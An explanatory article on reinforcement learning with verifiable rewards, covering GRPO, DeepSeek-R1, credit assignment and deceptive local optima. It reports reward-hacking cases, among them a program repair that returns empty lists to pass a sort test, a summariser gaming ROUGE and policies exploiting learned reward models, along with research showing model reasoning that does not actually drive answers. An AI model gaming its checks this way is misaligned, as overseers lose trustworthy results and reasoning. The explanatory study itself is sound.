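# Why verifiable rewards make reinforcement learning work, and when judging outputs is easier than writing a reward function

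## What is a verifiable reward, and what does reinforcement learning need from it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a rule gives the attempt a numerical score, and training adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more common. In the 2010s, its best-known successes were in games such as Go and Atari video games. Since about 2024, AI companies have also used it on a large scale to train language models (systems that write text), mostly on mathematics and programming.

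A short program can compute the reward for some tasks, such as arithmetic, because the answer is either right or wrong. Nobody knows how to write such a program for much else that people want, such as a clear explanation or a tactful letter, but most people can say which of two letters they prefer. Developers can also build a reward from these preferences, but it has different weaknesses.

### Policy, rollout and expected reward

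Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of an online textbook on training language models, gives the example of finding the sum of all the prime numbers below 20. The answer is 77. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply and draws one, so it may answer 77 one time and 75 (the sum without the 2) the next.

In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action or output a probability. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the question to the end of the reply. The reward function gives each rollout a number, here 1 if the final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the policy reaches 77 in three rollouts out of ten. Its expected reward on this question is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. When the reward is always 1 or 0, the expected reward equals the pass rate, the probability that a rollout is correct. If a second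 question has a pass rate of 0.9 and both come up equally often, the expected reward over the pair is 0.6. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to raise this average.

The general form, as *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) gives it, is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is an output from the policy $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, $r(x,y)$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over draws of $x$ and $y$. The formula contains no example answer for the policy to copy. Any output with a high $r$ counts as good, however the policy arrived at it, so the method can find solutions nobody thought of, but a carelessly written $r$ does a lot of damage.

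A robot or a game player acts many times within one rollout. For this case, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) defines the policy as a mapping from all the agent's past actions and observations to probabilities for its next action. The agent receives a reward at every step, and training raises the average reward or a sum that gives later rewards less weight.

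### Rewards that a program can check

A verifiable reward is one that a program, called a checker, computes by checking the output. The simplest checker compares the model's final answer with a known correct one. In the primes example, the model puts its final answer in a box or after a fixed phrase, and the checker finds it and tests whether it equals 77, ignoring the working.

A coding problem usually has many correct solutions, so the checker runs the program instead of comparing it with a reference answer. Lambert's example tests a function fib(n) for the Fibonacci numbers by checking that fib(0) returns 0, fib(1) returns 1 and fib(10) returns 55. A common rule gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails, though some developers make the reward proportional to the number of tests passed.

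Formal proof allows the strictest check. Lean is a language for writing proofs so precisely that a program, the Lean kernel, can verify every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system was trained in Lean. The state is the set of current hypotheses and open goals. An action is a tactic, a command that advances the proof, and the attempt ends when the proof is complete or time runs out. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher.

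A pass establishes something different in each case. A matching answer shows that the last number is right, but the working may still contain an error or a lucky guess. A proof that the kernel accepts is correct throughout, but the formal statement may be a poor translation of the intended problem. For code, as *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out, passing the public tests is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. A function that returned 0, 1 and 55 for Lambert's three inputs and nonsense for all others would receive the full reward. A reward is called verifiable because a program checks the output, regardless of how good the program is.

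The alternative is a learned judge, a model that scores outputs. Developers either train it on people's preferences, which makes it a reward model, or prompt a language model to act as a grader. Lambert contrasts the primes question with a request to explain opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative one gives up. A good explanation is clear, accurate, complete and helpful, and these qualities can't be checked against a stored answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes what developers lose by replacing a checker with a learned judge. A program gives the same output the same score every time, takes very little computing power, and scores in a way the developer understands. A learned judge requires running a second model and only approximates what people want, so the policy can learn to exploit its errors. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025),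 in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, accordingly used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic and learned rewards for general requests.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls rewards based on a rubric "semi-verifiable". Each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria, a judge model marks each criterion as met or not met, and a fixed formula combines the marks. The criteria are explicit, but a model still decides whether each one is met.

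### Where the name comes from

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for turning a pretrained language model into a usable assistant. Lambert, who worked on it, recalls that the original plan was to name the method after "ground truth" rewards. That phrase suits a mathematics problem with one right answer better than it suits code or precise instructions, where many different outputs can pass the same check.

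The recipe took over the objective of RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a model of people's judgements. It put a checking function $v(x,y)$ where that model had been:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(x)}\big[\,v(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]\,\big]$$

The function $v$ returns 10 for a correct output and 0 for anything else. The other term is a penalty, in which KL measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, here the model at the start of this stage, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Half of the 29,946 training prompts were mathematics problems with known answers, and half were instructions with a constraint that a program could test.

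The first gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter version's score rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH set. The 70-billion-parameter version stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K, where there was little room to improve. Adding a reward model's scores to the checker's gave noisier results than using the checker alone.

The idea is older than the name. *Tulu 3* credits earlier work that rewarded models for correct mathematics answers or used the results of running code, and Lambert remarks that updating a system on whether its answer was correct is almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. The *Tulu 3* recipe added a way to do this within general training while mostly preserving the model's other abilities.

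### Doing, demonstrating, judging and specifying

To use a verifiable reward, somebody has to specify the goal, which means writing a reward function, as a program, that is highest for the behaviour they want. Specifying a task is easy to confuse with doing, demonstrating or judging it. Doing a task means bringing about the result. Demonstrating it means producing an example that the learner can copy using its own actions. Judging it means saying whether an attempt is good, or which of two attempts is better.

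*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a method designed for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike ours. Someone who can do a backflip may still be unable to show such a robot what force to apply at each joint. The paper also mentions cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Most adults can do both, but it is far from clear how to write a reward function for either from a robot's sensor readings.

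| Task | Do it | Demonstrate it | Judge an attempt | Specify it as a formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a list | Easy | Easy | Easy | Easy, if the formula is complete |
| Robot backflip | Hard: somebody has to control every joint | Hard, for the same reason | Easy, from a short video | Hard |
| Summary of a post | Most readers can | Easy: write one | Fairly easy for someone who knows the post | No good formula known |
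| Dietary advice | Easy to write, hard to get right | An expert can write examples | Hard: the effects may take years to appear | Hard |

Even the sorting row's formula can be incomplete. It must check both that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the input. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a case where researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tested only for order. They were evaluating GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by a process modelled on evolution, on a sorting program that sometimes failed. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the test because an empty list counts as sorted. GenProg does not use reinforcement learning, but it depends on its score in the same way.

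A backflip is a clear example of a behavior that people can judge without specifying what makes it good. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that OpenAI staff spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip, but the result was less elegant than the backflip they trained using less than an hour of a person's comparisons.

People can provide example summaries and judge summaries, but they have no formula for what makes a summary good. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes a project that used both examples and judgements. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) reports that Salesforce researchers tried training a summariser directly on ROUGE, an automatic score for summaries, instead of on human judgements. Their model got the highest ROUGE score of those they compared, but it wrote broken sentence fragments.

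Dietary advice is a harder case because its quality is difficult to judge as well as to specify. A reader can tell whether the advice is clear, but whether it is good depends on the reader's health some years later. Until then, a reader comparing two answers may well prefer the more confident one. Leike and colleagues base their case for learned rewards on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They allow for exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can take as much work as finding it. Advice with delayed effects seems to be another exception.

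### Three conditions for success

Whatever its source, a reward leads training to the intended behaviour most reliably under three conditions.

- **The reward is well defined.** Its highest values belong to the behaviour the developer wants. The test that accepted an empty list fails here.
- **There is no deceptive local optimum**, meaning a poor solution that every small improvement leads towards and that every small change makes worse. Training proceeds by small changes, so it tends to stay there. Irpan passes on a colleague's story of an agent learning to navigate a room, where penalties were common, success was rare and walking out of bounds ended the attempt at no cost. The agent learned to leave at once.
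- **Rollouts are cheap.** Training needs a great many of them. Guo and colleagues cite long evaluation times as the reason they made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering.

A checker helps define success, provided the check is complete, and it usually takes little time or compute to run. By itself, it doesn't keep a policy from getting stuck in local optima. It also doesn't help a policy that never succeeds. Even a perfect proof checker gives every failed proof a 0, so a policy that produces only failed proofs can't learn from its scores what to try next.

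### Irpan's list, and what has changed

When Irpan, then a robotics researcher at Google Brain, was writing, problems rarely met all of these conditions. When people asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he usually said no, and he thought this was right at least 70% of the time. He drew on the existing successes to list features that made learning easier. None was strictly required, but the more of them a problem had, the better.

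- Near-unlimited experience. Atari games, Go and chess all run in software, so an agent can play them for as long as the computing budget lasts.
- A simplified problem. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 played only the early game, one against one, with the same character on both sides.
- Self-play, in which one agent controls both players of a competitive game. Irpan's guess was that opponents who improve at the same pace keep challenging each other.
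- A clean reward that is learnable and hard to game, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
- Frequent signal, if the reward is shaped, that is, if it also pays for partial progress. In Dota 2 an agent can earn something for every monster it kills and every attack that lands.

Strength in one feature could make up for weakness in another. In neural architecture search, where the policy designs neural networks, each rollout took a lot of compute because it meant training a whole network. Yet 12,800 rollouts were enough to produce a state-of-the-art design. Irpan attributed this partly to the reward, which was the trained network's accuracy and so reflected even a small improvement, such as from 70% to 71%.

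That was the situation in 2018, when an agent typically began with random behaviour. A pretrained language model begins with a good deal of competence, which makes a sparse reward, one given only for success, more useful. If the model's pass rate is one in a million, 16 rollouts will almost certainly all fail, but if it is one in ten, the chance of at least one success is about 81%. Training can then reinforce the successes using a plain right-or-wrong check, and shaping and self-play become less important. Irpan half expected this, since his list of possible futures included reinforcement learning as a fine-tuning step on top of other training. AlphaProof's network trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics, and then on some 300,000 steps from human-written proofs, before any reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning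 became viable only with the leading models of about 2024 onwards. A year later Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, described RLVR as the "de facto new major stage" of language-model training (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Experience has also become easier to generate, because a language model needs no robot or physics simulator to attempt a mathematics problem. Problems that come with a checker are now more often the scarce resource. Hubert and colleagues had too few problems in Lean, so they built a system that turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal ones. Of Irpan's requirements, the need for a clean reward has changed least. Guo and colleagues write that the key to drawing out a pretrained model's abilities is to provide hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, and they single out writing as a task for which a reliable reward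 is still difficult to build.

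## How does a right-or-wrong check turn into learning?

A checker gives each attempt a 1 or a 0, and training has to turn those scores into small changes to billions of parameters. The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same problem several times, and GRPO compares the scores.

### One training step

Suppose the policy attempts a problem eight times and the checker accepts two of the outputs. The step then goes like this.

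1. Average the eight rewards. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25, which is also a rough estimate of the pass rate.
2. Subtract the mean from each reward. This leaves +0.75 for a right output and −0.25 for a wrong one.
3. Divide by the standard deviation, which measures how much the eight rewards differ. For rewards of 1 and 0 it equals √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right output now has +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. This number is the output's advantage.
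4. Adjust the parameters to make outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to its size.

In symbols, following Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate*, the step is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},\qquad \Delta\theta=\eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $G$ is the number of outputs in the group, $\eta$ sets the step size, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the direction of parameter change that raises the log-probability of output $y_i$ fastest. This update is a policy gradient. It requires differentiating the policy's log-probabilities but not the reward, so any program that returns a number can serve as the checker.

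The advantages in a group always add up to zero. In the example, the two right outputs total +3.46 and the six wrong ones total −3.46. Real training runs also limit how far each step can move the policy. The objective stops rewarding further change once an output has become much more or less probable than when the policy produced it, and most recipes add a KL penalty like the one in *Tulu 3*.

An older method, PPO, compares each attempt with a prediction instead. A second network, the value model, estimates the final reward from a partial output. Guo and colleagues note that this network is usually about as large as the policy, and that the estimate is especially hard to make for long reasoning because the policy may later contradict what it wrote at the start. In their test on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual settings and nearly caught up after careful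 tuning. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it needs less computation and is easier to run.

If all eight outputs are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so subtracting the mean leaves 0 and the group has no effect on the parameters. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used a small open model's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate how often this would happen. With eight outputs per problem, 44% of groups would be all right or all wrong, and even with 64, 17% would be. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples extra ones to replace them.

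### Why learning is fastest near a pass rate of one half

A simple model shows how the strength of the signal depends on the pass rate $p$. It treats the policy on a single problem as a weighted coin that produces a right output with probability $p$. The policy's only parameter is $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds of success, which is 0 when $p$ is one half and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1.

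Raising $z$ slightly changes the log-probability of a right output at the rate $1-p$ and that of a wrong output at the rate $-p$. In a large group, if GRPO skipped the division, the advantages would also be $1-p$ and $-p$. A right output comes up with probability $p$ and a wrong one with probability $1-p$, so the expected push on the log-odds is

$$p\,(1-p)(1-p)+(1-p)(-p)(-p)=p(1-p)$$

Dividing by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, leaves $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Both expressions peak at one half and vanish at 0 and 1.

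| Pass rate | Push without the division | Push with the division | Chance that eight rollouts all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.8% |
| 25% | 0.188 | 0.433 | 10% |
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.218 | 66% |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.099 | 92% |

These pushes act on the log-odds. The change in the pass rate itself has another factor of $p(1-p)$, which gives $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$ with the division. Rad and colleagues derive the same law for the share of wrong outputs. By this formula, a pass rate of 1% rises more than a hundred times as slowly as one of 50%, and a pass rate of exactly 0 never changes. Progress on a hard problem should therefore follow an S-shaped curve, with a long slow start, a rapid middle and a slow finish.

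Developers use these results to choose problems. *DRIFT* (2026) concentrates full-strength GRPO updates on problems with pass rates between 20% and 80%, where at least 83.2% of groups contain both right and wrong outputs. *Prompt replay* (2026) speeds up training by reusing prompts that give a strong signal, and it also treats a 50% pass rate as ideal.

Bay and Yearick prove a version of this result for any policy, not only a coin. With right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update for one problem equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between two average directions: the one that makes the right outputs more probable, and the one that makes the wrong outputs more probable. The standard deviation behaves as in the table. The difference between the directions can vary from problem to problem, so a problem with a 20% pass rate may move the model more than one with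 a 50% pass rate if its right and wrong outputs differ more. The model also uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one can change the pass rate on another.

Whether to divide matters because the division shifts effort towards very easy and very hard problems. Bay and Yearick calculate that, on the same mathematics problems, those with pass rates below 10% or above 90% receive 24.7% of the total push with the division and 13.9% without it, assuming large groups. They also simulated training on 6,000 coin-like problems with groups of eight. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter reached an average pass rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. The shift looks like a benefit for a developer who mainly wants the hard problems solved, though critics of the division call it a difficulty bias.

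*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the advantage of a right output under GRPO as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and that of a wrong one as $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 10%, a success gets +3 and a failure −0.33, while at 90% a success gets +0.33 and a failure −3. GRPO thus amplifies rare successes early in training and penalises rare failures later.

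Mroueh also proves that, under mild assumptions, repeated rounds of GRPO with a KL penalty raise the pass rate above the reference model's if the reference model sometimes succeeds. The penalty limits how high the pass rate can go. With a very strong penalty (β = 1) and a starting pass rate of 25%, Mroueh's formula gives 77% after one full round and a limit of about 81%. With the weak penalties that developers tend to use, the limit is close to 100%. The proof assumes a policy that can represent any set of probabilities, which a real network can only approximate.

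### DeepSeek-R1 and the value of an exact check

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, made this kind of training famous. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of the paper by Guo and colleagues, describes two models. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no worked solutions to imitate, so it is the cleaner test of learning from a right-or-wrong check. R1's training also included example solutions and, near the end, learned rewards.

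R1-Zero's reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts. One was for accuracy, from an answer comparison or a set of tests. The other was for format, and required the model to put its reasoning between a pair of tags. Neither part depended on the content of the reasoning. The team included multiple-choice science questions but left out mathematical proofs, because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. (AlphaProof avoided that difficulty by working in Lean.)

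DeepSeek left neural reward models out of this training, including ones that grade individual steps, because the team had found that policies learn to exploit such models in large-scale runs. Retraining the reward model along the way would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

A learned judge's scores can change meaning as the policy changes. The judge learns from examples of outputs, and training then moves the policy towards outputs unlike those examples, where a high score may no longer indicate a good answer. A program that tests whether the answer equals 77 applies the same test at step 10,000 as at step 1. If the program has a flaw, the policy may find it, but the flaw doesn't grow as the outputs change.

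Guo and colleagues saw the problem when they trained against their reward model for helpfulness. Over about 700 steps, the reward scores rose while the policy's results on Codeforces programming problems fell. They therefore used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of R1's training. By contrast, R1-Zero trained on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps.

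An exact check also doesn't need a person to mark each attempt. Each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions with 16 outputs each, or about 5.3 million outputs over the whole run. Someone marking one output a minute as a full-time job would need more than 40 years. The run took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs (the chips used to train such models), or about $202,000 at the rental price the team assumed, not counting the pretraining. Lambert mentions a much longer run, nearly four weeks on 220 GPUs, for the open model Olmo 3.1 Think. He also notes that this kind of training can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, while ordinary training on example answers makes one or two passes.

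Training raised R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts gave 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's score. On the hardest of the five levels in the MATH set, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%, while accuracy on the easiest three levels soon reached 90–95% and stayed there.

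These scores are now out of date. By late 2026 the strongest AI systems were solving open research problems in mathematics, and a school competition can no longer measure their ability. Lambert lists 25 other technical reports on reasoning from 2025 alone, and the method remains in use. In July 2026 Bay and Yearick still called GRPO the workhorse of this kind of training.

R1-Zero's outputs also grew much longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as reasoning behaviour that nobody taught the model, and calls a sudden rise in "wait" an "aha moment". Nobody wrote a reward for checking one's work, so training must have favoured it because it went along with right answers. The suddenness is less impressive because "wait" became common only after step 8,000, and at step 8,200 the team doubled the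 maximum output length, which by its own account made both length and accuracy jump.

The training helped much less on tasks without a checkable answer. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers to general requests, R1-Zero scored 24.7% and the finished R1 scored 87.6%. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. R1 got a separate reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced its performance.

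### Which step deserved the credit?

The reward arrives once, at the end, and GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of the output. Suppose an attempt at the primes problem lists all eight primes correctly but adds them incorrectly. The update makes both the correct list and the mistake less probable. If another attempt makes two errors that cancel out, the update reinforces both. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reward shows whether the model was wrong, "but not where or why". Working out which steps caused a result is called credit assignment.

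GRPO handles this by averaging across outputs. In the group of eight, suppose both right outputs begin by listing the primes, and so do three of the six wrong ones. The list then gets a total push of 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +1.7. If a stock phrase appears in half of each group, one right output and three wrong ones, its pushes cancel. In general, a step becomes more probable if it is more common among right outputs than among wrong ones. With enough rollouts this picks out useful steps, but it also rewards steps that merely happen to accompany success, and long outputs can require a great many rollouts.

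One alternative, self-distillation (SDPO), gives the model extra information after the attempt, such as an error message or a correct solution. The same model then uses this information to recompute the probability of each token in its original output. Tokens that become less likely were probably mistakes, and training lowers their probability individually. Liu and colleagues noticed that SDPO doesn't focus on problems of middling difficulty as GRPO does, so they multiplied each problem's contribution by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Average accuracy on science questions and tool use rose by 3.2 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and by 1.8 for a 7-billion-parameter one. They also tried $p(1-p)$ on the larger model, but the square root worked better. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) adds rewards for how the reasoning proceeds, which can differ between attempts even when all the final answers are right.

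### Does the reasoning support the answer?

Since the reward depends only on the answer, the reasoning could in principle have no effect on the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two measures.

- **Causal importance.** They cut the model's reasoning off at each point, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. A score near 0 means that the reasoning made no difference, because the model had in effect settled on its answer beforehand.
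- **Sufficiency.** They deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if the second model reaches the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise.

Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, was trained on 40 kinds of puzzle. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40, and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40. Both measures rose reliably only where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points.

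A further experiment suggests why. Yu and colleagues repeated the training with the model answering without reasoning first. On the puzzles where both measures had ended low, this did about as well as training with reasoning, or slightly better. On the others, training with reasoning did 18 points better. So the model learned to answer directly where it could, and nothing in the reward kept its reasoning useful. This fits the averaging described above. If a piece of reasoning doesn't affect the answer, it should appear about equally often in right and wrong outputs, so its pushes should roughly cancel.

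The result matters to anyone who reads a model's reasoning to find out how it reached an answer, but it doesn't show that reasoning generally has no effect on the answer. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the main experiment used puzzles that the model could already solve some of the time. A model probably does need its reasoning to solve a long competition problem, where it can't simply guess the answer.

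The problem also seems fairly easy to reduce. Yu and colleagues took eight kinds of puzzle on which both measures had been close to zero and trained the model on example reasoning from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, causal importance after reinforcement learning was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without examples, and sufficiency was about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Accuracy also improved. They also tried adding either measure to the reward, which needs no examples. This generally raised both measures and left accuracy about the same, though it didn't reliably help on tasks where the model's accuracy started near zero. A model could earn the sufficiency reward just by copying the question into its reasoning, so they checked with a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained.

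## When does the search for reward get stuck on a poor solution?

Training can settle on a poor policy even when the checker never makes a mistake. Each update changes the policy slightly in the direction that raises expected reward, so training depends on the rewards near the current policy, not on the highest reward available. It can therefore get stuck in a deceptive local optimum, where every small change lowers the expected reward even though a better policy exists.

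### A worked example

Suppose a policy chooses left or right at each of ten steps, and goes right with probability $q$ every time. An episode pays 1 if it opens with two lefts, 10 if it opens with ten rights, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward and its slope are

$$J(q)=(1-q)^2+10q^{10},\qquad J'(q)=-2(1-q)+100q^{9}$$

Always going right is best because it earns 10 every time. But a policy that starts at $q=0.5$ chooses at random, so it opens with two lefts in one episode out of four and gets ten rights in one out of 1,024. At $q=0.5$, the slope of expected reward with respect to $q$ is about −0.8, so training lowers $q$ until the policy always goes left and earns 1.

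| $q$ | Chance of two lefts | Chance of ten rights | Expected reward | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.81 | −1.8 |
| 0.3 | 49% | 1 in 169,000 | 0.49 | −1.4 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1 in 1,024 | 0.26 | −0.8 |
| 0.59 | 17% | 1 in 196 | 0.22 | +0.05 |
| 0.7 | 9% | 1 in 35 | 0.37 | +3.4 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 1 in 3 | 3.50 | +38.5 |

From about $q=0.59$ upwards, the slope is positive and training raises the expected reward to 10. A small difference in the starting policy therefore decides the outcome, which is one reason pretraining helps. If a policy has already settled on going left, its expected reward would have to fall before it rose, and it wouldn't exceed 1 again until $q$ reached about 0.79.

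More rollouts wouldn't solve this, because the table uses the exact expected reward, which has no sampling error. A more flexible policy wouldn't solve it either. If the policy had a separate probability for each step, all starting at one half, the slope for the first step would still be about −0.48.

### The cheetah, and some recent cases

The best-known example from practice is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for its forward speed. Irpan shows a run in which it learned to move forward while lying on its back. He guesses that the robot first found, through random movements, that falling forward earned more reward than standing still. In his account, a burst of force then turned the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more, and by then wriggling along upside down was easier to learn than getting up and running.

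The reward here was for the right thing, so this differs from reward hacking, where a policy raises its score without achieving the goal. Irpan thought poor local optima were much more common than reward hacking. This was one practitioner's impression in 2018, mostly of policies that started from random behaviour, and he gave no counts.

The problem still occurs in a maze task that Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) built for *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, which closely resembles the worked example. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time, and 0.4 for reaching a safe square, which is very easy to reach. They wanted the policy to solve the mazes it could and use the safe square for the rest. Instead, within a few updates, GRPO and a similar method, RLOO, produced a policy that always went to the safe square.

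The safe square gives a reward of 0.4 every time, while heading for the goal gives a reward of 1 only if the policy solves the maze. As long as the policy solves fewer than 40% of the mazes it attempts, going to the safe square earns more on average, and the more often it goes there, the less practice it gets at mazes. Using RLOO, Arora and colleagues found that with a safe reward of 0.1, the policy almost stopped using the square. With 0.2, it kept some success but soon stopped improving, and every value they tried from 0.3 up led to the same collapse. Language models they trained to abstain from hard mathematics problems could also end up always abstaining.

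They also prove that the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability left on the other outcomes. This is the same effect as the $p(1-p)$ factor in the coin model: a policy that abstains 99.9% of the time gets almost no push back towards trying. Their remedy is to maximise

$$(1-c)\log p_S+c\log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ is the success rate, $p_E$ the error rate and $c$ a setting for how much caution the developer wants. As $p_S$ approaches 0 its logarithm falls without limit, so the push towards success stays strong. On AIME problems, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and cost only 3.1 percentage points of success, compared with ordinary right-or-wrong training. The method still needs an occasional success to learn from, since in a group of rollouts without any it can reinforce only falling back.

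Partial credit can also cause trouble even when there is no true local optimum. Suppose a model gives the best answer, worth 1, a sixth of the time, a decent answer worth 0.9 two thirds of the time, and a worthless answer otherwise. A plain policy-gradient step changes each answer's log-odds score in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The decent answer's score rises by 0.089 and the best answer's by only 0.039, because the decent answer is much more likely. The average reward rises, but the best answer becomes slightly less likely.

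The best answer would eventually recover, but that can take extremely long. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that on some problems, the starting model gives the best answer at least a sixth of the time, but training makes that answer exponentially rare while the reward steadily rises. Recovery then takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow the needed improvement is too weak to protect the best answer. Repeatedly replacing the reference model with the latest policy helps, because it allows a strong penalty without permanently holding the policy near its starting point.

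A right-or-wrong reward on a single problem rules out this failure, because the expected reward is then the pass rate. But outputs can still lose variety. According to *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO-type training often makes outputs too uniform too early and settles on a local optimum. Single-attempt accuracy rises, but the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds falls.

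### Searching for new behaviour instead of reward

If following the reward leads to a poor solution, one option is to stop following it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tried this with simulated robots in a maze. They used evolution instead of reinforcement learning. A program kept a population of small neural networks, selected the highest-scoring ones and made altered copies of them. The usual score was how close the robot ended up to the goal. This is a reasonable measure, but the maze had dead ends near the goal, and the correct route first led away from it.

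Novelty search replaced that score with one for ending up somewhere new:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here $x$ is the place where a robot finished, and $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the nearest places where other robots finished. Those robots come from the current population and from an archive of earlier robots that were novel when they finished. Once many robots have finished in a dead end, finishing there scores almost nothing, so the search has to try other places. The program checked whether a robot had reached the goal only to know when to stop.

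On the harder of two mazes, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. Selecting robots by their distance to the goal succeeded in 3 runs and selecting them at random succeeded in 4, so the distance score was no better than random selection. On the easier maze, novelty search and distance search always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and distance search about 56,000.

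Novelty search depends on the number of new behaviors being limited. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, robots could finish somewhere new by wandering off in a slightly different direction. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for the distance score. The results also depend on how difference is measured. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, which treats opposite sides of the maze as the same place, the success rate on the original hard maze fell to 11 of 40. A language model can produce endless new nonsense, so novelty alone would probably be a poor guide for it.

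Go-Explore kept the reward but changed where exploration starts. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, which *Nature* published in 2021, blamed earlier failures on two problems. An algorithm could lose track of a promising place it had once reached, or the random actions it used for exploring could stop it from getting back there. Go-Explore deals with both by repeating a short loop:

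1. Choose a situation from an archive of situations reached so far.
2. Return to it directly, by restoring the saved state of the simulator.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Add any new situations to the archive, and if there is now a better route to an old one, keep that route.

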